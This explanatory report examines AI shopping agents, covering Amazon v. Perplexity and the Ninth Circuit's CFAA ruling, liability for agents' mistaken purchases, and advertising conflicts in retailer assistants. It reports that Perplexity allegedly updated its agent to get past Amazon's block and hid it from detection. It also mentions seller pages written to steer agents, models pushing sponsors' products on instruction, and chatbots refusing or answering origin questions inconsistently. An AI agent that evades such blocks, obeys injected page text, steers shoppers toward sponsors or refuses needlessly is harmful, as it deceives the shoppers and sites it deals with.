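A company's partnership with Meta doesn't show how it would treat a small developer's agent. Home Depot's rule is more useful to that developer because it sets a condition that any agent could try to meet. Amazon has asked agents to identify themselves but has not promised to admit those that do.

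Many smaller merchants couldn't offer agents much even if they wanted to. In a separate report, PYMNTS found that only 15% of merchants have product data ready for agents to read. An agent can't reliably choose a drill from a shop whose catalogue leaves out the voltage or whether the battery is included.

### Could Amazon change its mind?

Jassy has not ruled out an agreement. On the October call he said "we anticipate working with horizontal agents", meaning general assistants like Muse that shop at many stores. But he expects Alexa for Shopping to be "the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon", and argues that it has an advantage because it already has their purchase history, address and payment details.

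Zuckerberg sounded open to an agreement too. He said that not every company wants to be an early adopter and that Meta will work with companies on terms that make sense for them. But Amazon publicly asked Meta in September to remove the store from Muse altogether, which left little to negotiate.

Amazon has reached terms on other business with companies whose agents it blocks. Its third-quarter results list Meta and OpenAI among the customers that signed new agreements with AWS. These contracts cover cloud services and don't give either company's agents access to Amazon's store.

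If Amazon admitted Muse, it could still protect Alexa for Shopping by giving outside agents fewer functions. It might let Muse reorder a household's usual detergent but keep the year of price history for its own assistant. It could also charge Meta for access, or require Muse to show sponsored products. A customer who uses Muse to avoid adverts would then see them in her conversation with it.

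## Can a retailer legally keep a shopper's agent out?

A retailer in the United States can ban outside agents in its terms of use and try to block them with software. It has a much weaker case if it accuses an agent's maker of hacking, at least when the agent runs in a browser on the shopper's computer. A federal appeals court reached that conclusion in August 2026, in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. The court did not decide whether the same applies when an agent runs on its maker's computers, as Meta's Muse does.

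### From a warning to a court order

The lawsuit concerns the assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. Before Comet came out in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. On 19 August Amazon set up a technical barrier against Comet. Amazon alleges in its complaint that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon contacted Srinivas twice more in September. On 31 October, in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" and told it to stop at once.

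Amazon sued four days later. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet is shopping for someone. Perplexity replied that easier shopping brings "more transactions and happier customers" and that customers' login details stay on their own devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

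Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that makes one side stop doing something while the lawsuit continues. Because the court hasn't yet heard the whole case, the party asking has to show that it will probably win, that without the order it will probably suffer harm the court can't repair later, that refusing the order would hurt it more than granting the order would hurt the other side, and that the order would serve the public interest.

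Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, after indicating that it was a close call. She delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court put the injunction on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

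### Two laws against hacking

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984 to deal with hacking. It now covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Under the part Amazon used, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had, and obtained information. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon counted the time its employees spent on tools to detect and block Comet, and Chesney accepted that this time cost far more than $5,000.

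California has a similar law from 1987, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" someone or something else to access it. Both laws also define crimes, which later helped Perplexity.

The lawsuit came to depend on the word "access". Suppose the aunt asks Comet's assistant to buy a case of markers on Amazon:

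1. The browser on her laptop requests a page, and Amazon sends it to the laptop.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next action, such as opening the $24 case, and send the assistant an instruction.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Amazon's servers exchange data only with the shopper's laptop, but Perplexity's servers help determine what the laptop requests. The two companies largely agreed on this description but disagreed about who was accessing Amazon's computers.

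### Each side's argument

Amazon's argument went roughly as follows:

1. The assistant chooses its own actions on the site. Perplexity itself had said that it behaves like an efficient human shopper.
2. Perplexity's servers direct those actions, so they count as Perplexity's.
3. Perplexity therefore enters customers' accounts on Amazon's computers.
4. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out, and a customer's permission can't override that.
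5. Perplexity therefore accesses Amazon's computers without authorisation.

The fourth step comes from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks, and it sent promotional messages through Facebook with its users' permission. It continued after Facebook told it by letter to stop, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this reasoning to an AI agent before Chesney did.

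Perplexity disputed the second and third steps:

1. To access a computer means to gain entry to it, as the Supreme Court put it in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*.
2. No Perplexity computer ever connects to Amazon's. Pages go to the customer's computer, and Perplexity receives only screenshots from there.
3. The assistant is software with no intentions beyond what the customer tells it to do, much like a browser that fills in her address at checkout.
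4. The customer is therefore the one who enters, and she is allowed to use her own account.

Amazon's warnings matter a great deal under these laws if Perplexity is the one entering the customer's account, as Amazon argues, but they don't matter if the customer is, as Perplexity argues, because Amazon never told her to stay out.

News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, argued in a brief that Perplexity itself accesses the site and that news organisations need to control who reads their pages. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) supported Perplexity, as did Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and others.

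At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. Tung added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. The key analogy helps Amazon, because a landlord who has banned a visitor can object even if a tenant lends the visitor a key. Perplexity's argument is stronger if its agent is compared to a browser that fills in an address.

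### The Ninth Circuit's answer

On 4 August 2026 the court lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

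Calling the assistant a tool doesn't settle the matter, because a person can use a tool to enter. Smith therefore asked whether Perplexity uses the assistant to enter Amazon's computers, and answered no. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but these activities "by themselves" don't amount to gaining entry. The opinion contains little explanation of why deciding the next click falls short of entering, although this was central to Amazon's argument.

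Smith's other reasons are more persuasive. Courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused, and they read the CFAA the same way in civil cases. Amazon's interpretation could also make customers criminals, since someone who sends a banned agent into a store might be aiding a crime. Smith doubted that Congress wanted the aunt to risk prosecution for buying markers this way.

The court did not overrule *Power Ventures*. Smith pointed out that the judges in that case had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on whether that access was authorised. The court also did not rely entirely on Perplexity's preferred precedent, a 2022 trial court decision about BrandTotal, whose browser extension recorded data that Facebook had already sent to its users. The extension only collected data, whereas Comet's assistant also clicks and makes purchases.

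The Californian claim failed for the same reason. Smith accepted that California's definition of access might be broader but still thought the customer was the one accessing the site. The opinion is weaker here because the Californian law also covers causing access, and Perplexity's instructions could be said to cause the customer's access.

Amazon also did badly on the other parts of the test. It argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but Smith found this harm abstract. Smith was also unsure how far customers would hold the assistant responsible, since they had chosen to use it. According to Perplexity, Amazon's security expert couldn't reproduce all the dangers he described. Only one of his examples involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon. Amazon has since made similar complaints about Muse, so it would probably need better evidence to get an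 injunction against Meta on those grounds.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, called Chesney's order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents, and thought the Ninth Circuit seemed to agree. Smith said more mildly that Chesney had erred in analysing access. Chesney's reliance on *Power Ventures* was understandable, since no appeals court had yet treated who gains access and who has permission as separate questions.

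### What Amazon did next

On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). Amazon called Comet's assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon could still petition the Supreme Court. It normally has 90 days from the refusal, so the deadline is 9 December 2026 unless it gets an extension. No news outlet appears to have reported a petition by 5 December.

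The lawsuit continues in San Francisco, because the Ninth Circuit ruled only on the injunction. On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed a revised complaint. Constantin reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, and that the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how the assistant connects to Amazon. Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court, so evidence that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon directly would remove one of the main grounds for the ruling.

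### Terms of use

Smith wrote in a footnote that the ruling doesn't prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Amazon can therefore forbid customers to send agents and enforce that rule as a contract.

The simplest way to enforce a ban on shopping agents is to close the accounts of customers who break it. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that nothing in the court record suggests Amazon has done this to anyone using Comet, probably because it would lose their business. If the aunt spends $1,500 a year at Amazon (an invented figure), closing her account over a $24 case of markers would cost the company far more than it saved.

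Suing the agent's maker avoids this problem but creates another. The aunt agreed to Amazon's conditions when she opened her account. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also agreed to them, or find a claim that doesn't depend on such an agreement. It could, for example, accuse Perplexity of tortious interference, which here means inducing customers to break their agreements with Amazon. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists tortious interference among the claims the court left open.

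LinkedIn used a contract claim to stop hiQ, a data company that collected information from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA in 2022, but the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity could likewise defeat the hacking claim and still have to leave Amazon's store. But hiQ had broken its own agreement with LinkedIn, whereas Comet works through customers' accounts.

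Ropes & Gray also mention trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property, in this case Amazon's servers. This claim looks less promising because California courts generally want evidence that the intruder damaged or slowed the computers, and an assistant that opens a few product pages hardly burdens them.

### Blocks and disguises

The ruling denied Amazon a court order against Perplexity, but it doesn't require Amazon to give Comet access. Amazon can still build software that detects and blocks the assistant.

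The difficult part of keeping a shopper's agent out is recognising it. With each request, a browser sends the website a short piece of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when a customer had switched on the assistant. The companies also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon blocked the assistant. Smith noted this dispute in a footnote but didn't resolve it.

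Under the court's reasoning, if the customer is the one accessing the site, she still is when her software gives a misleading name. The misleading name could affect whether the access was authorised, but the court did not reach that question.

Wu argues that getting around such a block shouldn't count as hacking even then. Amazon's barrier stopped a particular kind of software but left the customer's password valid, so Wu regards it as a term of service written in code. The Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren* whether limits of this kind count as barriers under the CFAA. Wu's distinction is sensible for a customer who prefers another browser, but it is less convincing when a company updates its product specifically to get past a block, as Perplexity may have done, because the company knows what the store has refused.

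A right to block agents also does little to help a retailer if the agents' makers are allowed to disguise them. Amazon could block Comet, see a new version the next day and have to start again. A court might address this under another law. WSGR Data Advisor mentions the federal ban on bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works as one possibility, though that ban doesn't fit a checkout page well.

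### Agents on the maker's servers

Comet runs on the customer's computer, but many agents don't. Muse uses virtual machines in Meta's cloud, and Wu notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent also works on its own virtual computer. Such agents can keep working while the customer's laptop is shut, for example to wait overnight for a price to fall.

Suppose the aunt gives Muse the same request for markers.

| | Comet | Muse |
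|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the markers | The aunt | The aunt |
| Whose systems work out the next click | Perplexity's | Meta's |
| Which computer contacts Amazon | The aunt's laptop | A virtual machine run by Meta |
| Where her login is stored | On her device, according to Perplexity | In Meta's secure storage |
| Has Amazon told the maker to stay out? | Yes | Yes |

Smith considered it important that Perplexity doesn't communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Meta's machines do, so Meta couldn't use that defence. Smith also expressly left open whether a company could control its assistant "in such a way as to gain entry" to Amazon's servers.

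But the computer's location can't settle the question by itself. People can rent a virtual computer from Amazon's cloud division to browse the web. If the aunt rented one and used it to buy her markers by hand from Walmart's website, nobody would accuse Amazon of breaking into the site. Amazon would own the machine that connected to it, but the aunt would make every decision.

Directing the clicks isn't enough either, because Perplexity's servers did that for Comet and the court still found that the customer had entered. With Muse, Meta runs both the machine that contacts the store and the software that controls what the machine does there. That makes it easier to argue that Meta enters, so Amazon would probably have a better hacking case against Meta than it had against Perplexity. If a court agreed, *Power Ventures* would matter again, and the aunt's permission might not be enough once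 Amazon had told Meta to leave.

Meta would still have good arguments. The law would be just as ambiguous, which favours the defendant, and customers would face the same risk of prosecution for helping. It would also be strange if the aunt's purchase became part of a crime only because the request came from a data centre instead of her kitchen.

Wu therefore proposes that an agent's permission to enter depend on whose purposes it serves. An agent carrying out a customer's request would share her permission, wherever the agent runs, but would lose it if its maker used the visit for its own purposes. For instance, Muse could open ten pages to find the aunt cheap markers, but not to build a price database for Meta.

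This is fairer to the customer but harder to apply. In both cases, Amazon would see ten visits to pages about markers but not the request behind them. Wu answers that the store can examine the agent's visits and get the rest of the evidence from the agent's maker during a lawsuit. That might work for Amazon, but a small shop that suspects an agent of copying its catalogue may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

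For now, both law firms' advice gives developers a reason to keep agents on customers' devices. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that developers avoid connecting their own systems directly to other companies' websites. An agent that runs on the customer's device may be legally safer even if it works less well.

### Where the ruling applies

The Ninth Circuit covers nine western states, including California and Washington, where many of the companies in this dispute have their headquarters. Federal trial courts in those states must follow its reading of the CFAA. According to WSGR Data Advisor, it is the first federal appeals court to rule on how that law applies to AI agents. Judges elsewhere will probably study the opinion for that reason, but they may disagree with it. Walmart is based in Arkansas and Home Depot in Georgia, both outside the Ninth Circuit. If either sued an agent's maker in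 its home state, the court could reach a different answer.

The Ninth Circuit also has to follow California's courts on the meaning of California law. Those courts could decide that an agent's maker "causes" access even when the customer is the one who enters.

The ruling does not apply in Europe. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also forbids unauthorised access to computers, but a British court would have to decide for itself whether the shopper or the agent's maker had gained that access.

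## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

The shopper usually pays first and gets the money back if the store accepts a return. If it doesn't, her legal protection is weak, because US law mostly treats a purchase by an agent she authorised as her own. Her protection is much stronger if a criminal takes over the agent. She may also have a claim against the company that made the agent, but the law on such claims is less settled.

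### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a woman asks an agent for unscented detergent and lets it spend up to $50 without asking her. The agent might misread the request and buy the lavender version. It might spend $80 without asking. A seller's page might mislead it with a false description or with text written to steer software. Or a criminal might take control of the agent and order headphones to another address.

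| Failure | Returns | Card rules | Contract law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads the request | The retailer refunds her if it accepts the item back | The payment probably counts as authorised | She probably owes the store, but may have a claim against the agent's maker |
| Agent exceeds its permission | The same | Often authorised, if she gave the agent the means to pay | Depends largely on whether the store knew about the limit |
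| Seller's page misleads the agent | The seller or marketplace should refund her | She can dispute goods that differ from what the seller agreed to deliver, and the seller usually loses the money | The seller has broken the contract if the goods don't match the description |
| Criminal takes over | Little help, since she doesn't have the goods | The card issuer refunds most or all of it, and may recover the money from the store | She probably owes the store nothing |

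Walmart stores the customer's spending limit, so if she set it at $50 and Walmart's system let an $80 order through, the company would have little excuse for keeping her money. But if she had told only the agent to stay under $50, Walmart wouldn't have known about the limit.

A customer who buys from an independent seller on Amazon can also ask Amazon for a refund. The *A-to-z Guarantee* covers the delivery and condition of items that the seller ships, for up to 90 days after the last possible delivery date. A refund is harder to get if a page steered the agent but the goods match their description, because the seller delivered what the agent ordered.

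Sometimes a seller pays for a mistake it didn't make. Modern Retail found that Amazon's Buy for Me feature took orders for products Angie Chua no longer sold, and that she cancelled several of them and refunded the customers. One of her vinyl stickers had appeared on Amazon with a photo of trousers.

### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can act without a person reviewing what it does. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. An order that an AI agent places with a store's software can therefore be valid even if nobody saw it.

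The drafters mainly had simpler programs in mind, such as a stock system that reorders paper when only ten boxes are left. In their official commentary, they also foresaw software that acts autonomously, and they left courts to adapt the definition.

The Act also has a rule for mistakes, but it fits delegated purchases badly. A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's software can cancel the deal if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She has to report it promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. This could help a shopper who types 12 instead of 1 on a site with no review page. If her own agent orders 12, she has even less chance to correct the order, but the rule probably doesn't apply because she made no error in dealing with the store's software.

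### When is a payment unauthorised?

A shopper who can't return something may ask her bank for the money back. For debit cards, the main rules are in Regulation E. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the law presumes a payment is authorised if the shopper gave an agent her credentials to make payments. This holds even if the agent does something she didn't intend, unless she has told the bank that the agent no longer has her permission.

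Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from what the shopper told the agent to do. Implied authority covers what the task requires, such as paying for delivery. Apparent authority depends on what the store could reasonably believe from the shopper's own conduct, so it can exist even when the agent did not follow their instructions.

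Regulation Z lets a shopper dispute goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some shoppers who just dislike what an agent chose to claim that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant bears the loss in practice.

If the payment was unauthorised, the shopper loses little as long as she reports it quickly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the usual caps on her liability as $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards. According to the banking software company Backbase, the debit card cap is $50 if she reports the problem within two days, but her liability can eventually become unlimited if she doesn't report it.

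These rules work better for stolen cards than for agents that misunderstand their owners. Payments Industry Intelligence's *When AI shops on your behalf, who owns the transaction?* points out that payment systems have long treated a consumer's click as proof that she meant to buy. When an agent buys for her, her last click may have been months earlier, when she gave it permission.

Regulation E also defines an unauthorised payment as one made by a "person" other than the consumer, and Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* notes that it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person. The answer may not help the shopper much. If the agent is a person, she gave that person access to her money. If it is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant under a different law, she presumably made the payment herself.

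Banks must also correct "incorrect" transfers, and Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that they could have to pay for agents' mistakes. But it seems difficult for a shopper to show that a transfer was incorrect if the bank sent exactly what the store charged.

### Claims against the agent's maker

Payment law doesn't settle a dispute between the shopper and the company behind her agent. Goodwin says such cases will depend on what the shopper said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but allows only an hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, even though she never said so.

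The agent's maker could avoid many of these disputes by showing the user the terms before each purchase. But the user would then have to approve every order, which she wanted to avoid by using an agent.

FBT Gibbons' *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* calls this problem "misauthorized commerce" and suggests that companies agree by contract in advance on who covers the loss. That would make liability clearer, but shoppers rarely get to negotiate such contracts.

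### What the stores' terms say

Amazon's terms leave most of the risk with the customer. Customers accept responsibility for "all activities that occur under your account or password" under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025). ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use*, which tracks changes to the document, shows the same clause in the 14 August 2026 version.

Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) cover Alexa services in general, including purchases, but don't name Alexa for Shopping. They warn that Alexa may take "an action different from what you requested" and limit Amazon's total liability for a claim to $50 unless the law requires more. Purchasing is on by default, but customers can require a spoken code for voice orders or turn voice purchasing off.

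If Alexa bought a $300 vacuum cleaner instead of a $30 one, the customer would be better off returning it than claiming damages. Her rights against her card issuer come from federal law, so Amazon's terms don't remove them.

Since August, customers have also had to take most disputes with Amazon to individual arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) reports that they must first contact customer service and then negotiate for 60 days, though they can still use small claims court. An arbitrator's decision sets no precedent for other customers, so complaints about Alexa's purchases will do little to clarify the law if most of them end in arbitration.

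Walmart also requires arbitration, according to ConductAtlas' *Walmart Terms of Use*. In its general terms of September 2026, as extracted by ConductAtlas, Walmart tells customers to "review and verify" what its AI features produce before buying. Under another clause, a price generated by those features isn't an offer to sell at that price. These clauses are reasonable for Sparky, but they would make much less sense for a delegated purchase, where nobody is there to check.

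Walmart bars outside agents from going beyond what the shopper intends. This rule helps Walmart act against an agent's maker, but it doesn't necessarily let the shopper sue. Walmart also compares using an agent to adding a cardholder to a credit card account. That comparison is less favourable to the shopper, because the account holder normally has to pay for what the added cardholder buys, though she can still use Walmart's returns process.

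Target's terms are more explicit, treating purchases by an approved agent as the customer's own and making the customer responsible for reviewing what the agent does, according to SlashGear's *You Should Remember This Warning When Using An AI Shopping Agent*. Customers can still return or exchange the goods. SlashGear also cites the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which objects that companies should share the responsibility with users. The objection has some force, since the agent's maker, unlike the shopper, can improve it.

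### Twelve bags of coffee

Suppose a customer lets an agent spend up to $200 at Walmart without asking. She tells it to buy "the usual coffee", meaning the two $16 bags she normally gets. The agent orders twelve bags of the right brand for $192, which is within the limit. (The prices are made up.)

Whether she authorised the order depends partly on whose point of view a court takes. "The usual coffee" most naturally refers to the quantity as well as the brand, so the agent probably had no actual authority to buy twelve. But she had linked the agent to her account, and the order Walmart received was below the limit she had set. That looks like apparent authority, and she would probably owe Walmart the $192.

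She could reply that Walmart had her order history and should have noticed that twelve bags was unusual. This is fair, but people do stock up on coffee, and Walmart couldn't know that she hadn't asked for it. The spending limit is only a maximum, so it doesn't prove that she wanted twelve bags, but it does make it harder to argue that Walmart should have refused the order.

The most useful evidence would be the customer's conversation with the agent. If she had added "we're having the whole office over", twelve bags might be a sensible guess. Her past orders would matter too, because the agent might have copied a large order from last Christmas. If the product page had presented a case of twelve as a single bag, the seller would be at fault. A login from an unfamiliar device would suggest somebody else had placed the order.

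Different companies hold these records. The agent's maker has the conversation, Walmart has the permission and the order, and the bank may have little more than the amount and the store's name. JD Supra's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* therefore stresses the need for systems that can show which instruction an agent followed. If the customer claims that the payment was unauthorised, federal law requires the bank or card issuer to prove otherwise, so missing records may help her. In a claim against the agent's maker, she would normally have to prove her case, so she should keep a copy of the conversation.

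The simplest solution is to return the ten extra bags for a $160 refund, but food can be difficult to return. Fine Print Decoder's *Amazon Return Policy*, an unofficial summary, lists perishables among the items Amazon doesn't take back but doesn't specify whether they include coffee.

If the store refuses a return, she could tell her credit card issuer that she never accepted the ten bags. That argument gets weaker if she opens them. She could also seek compensation from the agent's maker, but if she drinks the coffee over the next few months, she will have lost much less than $160. Few people would sue over that, so the store's return policy will probably decide who pays.

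### When the buyer is a company

An agent can probably commit a company to a subscription or licence if the company has given it the means to buy. The company's internal rules may not change this, because the vendor usually can't see them.

Suppose a company that runs garden centres lets its agent buy software by the month for up to $200, but requires a manager to approve anything longer. A vendor offers a one-year contract at $100 a month, and the agent accepts. A check on the amount wouldn't stop the purchase because the first payment is only $100, but the company now owes $1,200 over the year. The agent broke the rule, but the vendor could reasonably believe the agent had authority. The company would have a better case if the vendor knew that the agent could only buy by the month.

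A licence can also impose obligations beyond the price, such as a limit on how many employees may use the software. If the agent had authority to accept the licence, its terms usually bind the company even if nobody read them.

Companies also have less protection when they pay. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers commercial payment orders. According to Goodwin, if a company and its bank agree on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally has to honour the payment even if it was unauthorised.

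AWS's audit log can help show what an agent bought and when. To show whether the agent had permission, the company would also need the instruction the agent received, the rules in force that day and any approval a person gave. If a manager lowers the spending limit from $500 to $200 in March and the company hasn't kept the old rules, the manager may not be able to tell whether a $300 purchase in February was allowed.

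### Regulators and card networks

Regulators have said little about who should pay for an agent's mistake. Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling card disputes, says no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK settles whether an agent's overspending or wrong purchase is an unauthorised transaction. It reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has signalled that existing law applies to agents. That could help against a seller that deceives shoppers or a maker that exaggerates what its agent can do, but it doesn't settle who pays for an honest mistake. In a September 2026 speech, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller listed liability, fraud and sign-in checks among the open problems.

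Card networks have moved faster. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce her limits and keep records. Those records could help settle the coffee dispute, but following Visa's rules doesn't protect a company from a customer's lawsuit.

*Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the payment processor Worldpay, describes a Mastercard framework that lets merchants accept agents' payments under their existing card agreements. American Express went further in April 2026, when it committed to back purchases that registered agents make for its cardholders. How much this helps a shopper whose agent mistakenly buys twelve bags of coffee depends on whether the commitment covers bad choices as well as fraud.

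Worldpay notes that none of this has yet produced a liability shift, a card payment rule that moves a loss from one party to another. For example, the loss moves from a store to a card issuer when the store has carried out an agreed security check. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has set up a task force to study how those standards could support agents.

Another approach is to give the agent its own virtual card. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that the payments processor FIS supports cards with built-in spending limits and lists of permitted merchants. A card that worked only at Walmart, with a $50 limit, would reduce what a criminal could steal and would block the twelve-bag order for exceeding the limit.

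## Whose interests guide what the agent picks?

A retailer's agent chooses products for the shopper, but the retailer decides how it chooses and earns more from some products than from others. Nobody outside Walmart or Amazon has shown that a payment can determine what their assistants put in a cart. But experiments show that AI models will push a sponsor's products when their operator tells them to, and that few shoppers notice. Even without such an instruction, a line of sales text or a product's place in a list can change what an agent picks.

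### What the store earns from each choice

Suppose the aunt asks a store's agent for a case of markers, and three would suit her nephew equally well. (All the amounts are invented.)

| Markers | Price | Store's profit on the sale | Advertising fee | Store's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store's own brand | $22 | $7 | $0 | $7 |
| Well-known brand | $24 | $4 | $0 | $4 |
| Advertised brand | $27 | $4 | $2 | $6 |

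The own-brand case is best for both the aunt and the store. If it sells out, the aunt would prefer the $24 case, but the store would earn more from the $27 one. Recommending the $27 case would cost her an extra $3 and earn the store an extra $2.

Some evidence suggests that Amazon has favoured its own brands in search results. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes how journalists at The Markup collected the top two products from many Amazon searches and built a model to predict which came first. Amazon's ownership of the brand was the most important factor in the model, ahead of reviews.

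An agent that favors its retailer's own brands may harm shoppers less than it harms rival sellers. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) hid Amazon's own brands from people shopping on its site. The shoppers switched to products that were similar in most respects, and they didn't search harder or go to other retailers more often.

Outside agents can have conflicts of interest too. If an agent's maker earned a 3% commission from one shop and nothing from another, it would have a reason to send the aunt to the first shop even if the second were cheaper. Some makers also sell advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and the ads reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

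ChatGPT also tends to present its suggestions as personal opinions. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 2,528 real requests for shopping advice to test chatbots. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the answers where it recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. A shopper may trust "I'd buy this one" more than a list, although the chatbot has never used any of the products.

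### Advertising in the two assistants

Walmart tested ads in Sparky in autumn 2025 and now shows them as "sponsored prompts" when customers ask for recommendations, according to Market Realist's *Walmart is quietly looking to cash in on AI* (2026). Judging by the name, these appear to be questions that customers can tap, such as "Which markers wash out of clothes?", with the advertiser's product in the answer. Khurrum Malik of Walmart Connect, Walmart's advertising business, called Sparky "an interesting new surface" for ads.

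Besides the assistant that helps customers choose products, Walmart has one called Marty for the companies that advertise with it. Marty helps these companies reach customers by reporting on their campaigns and advising them on keywords and how much to bid.

Amazon's assistant has carried promotions since 2024, when it was still called Rufus, and its replies to text messages can include sponsored products.

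Retailers can easily label a sponsored prompt or product card, but it is less clear how a label would work in a cart that the agent has filled. When Sparky turns "paper plates" into a $16.99 set, the customer doesn't see the plates it didn't choose. The cart would look the same whether a payment had put that set on Sparky's shortlist, moved it up the list or had no effect.

Rijo points out that Walmart's October post about the list feature doesn't mention advertising. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether a payment can determine which product its assistant adds to a cart. A clear answer would matter more for purchases that nobody approves, because the customer would have no chance to notice an ad label.

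### The made-in-USA accusation

In September 2026, US senators Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, and Rick Scott, a Republican, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate whether both companies' assistants suppress American-made products (Sunil, 2026, *Amazon, Walmart shopping chatbots accused of suppressing ‘Made in USA’ products*). They relied on *Made in America, Hidden by AI* (Meyer and Harris, 2026), a July report from a Columbia Law School centre that former FTC chair Lina Khan helped to found. Khan sued Amazon over an alleged monopoly while she was at the FTC.

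In the main test, researchers asked Alexa for Shopping to find fly-fishing reels made in the USA, and it replied that it didn't have access to that information. When they asked for reels made in China, it gave them a detailed list with recommendations (Steiner, 2026, *Study Says Amazon, Walmart Suppress American Made*). When they changed "Made in the USA" to "in USA", it listed American reels (Baratta, 2026, The American Prospect). The Wall Street Journal reproduced the pattern.

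Sparky was also inconsistent. It first declined to judge whether the "Made in USA" claims in a shopping cart were reliable. After the Journal reworded the request, Sparky ranked the products from "high confidence" to "likely not U.S. made", according to PPC Land. It called refusals like its first one "overly cautious".

Meyer and Harris also found dozens of products with false or contradictory origin claims. They said only a lack of time kept them from finding more (Adams, 2026, *Walmart and Amazon’s AI Chatbots Can Spot ‘Made in USA’ Fraud*). This shows that such listings are easy to find, but not what share of "Made in USA" claims are false.

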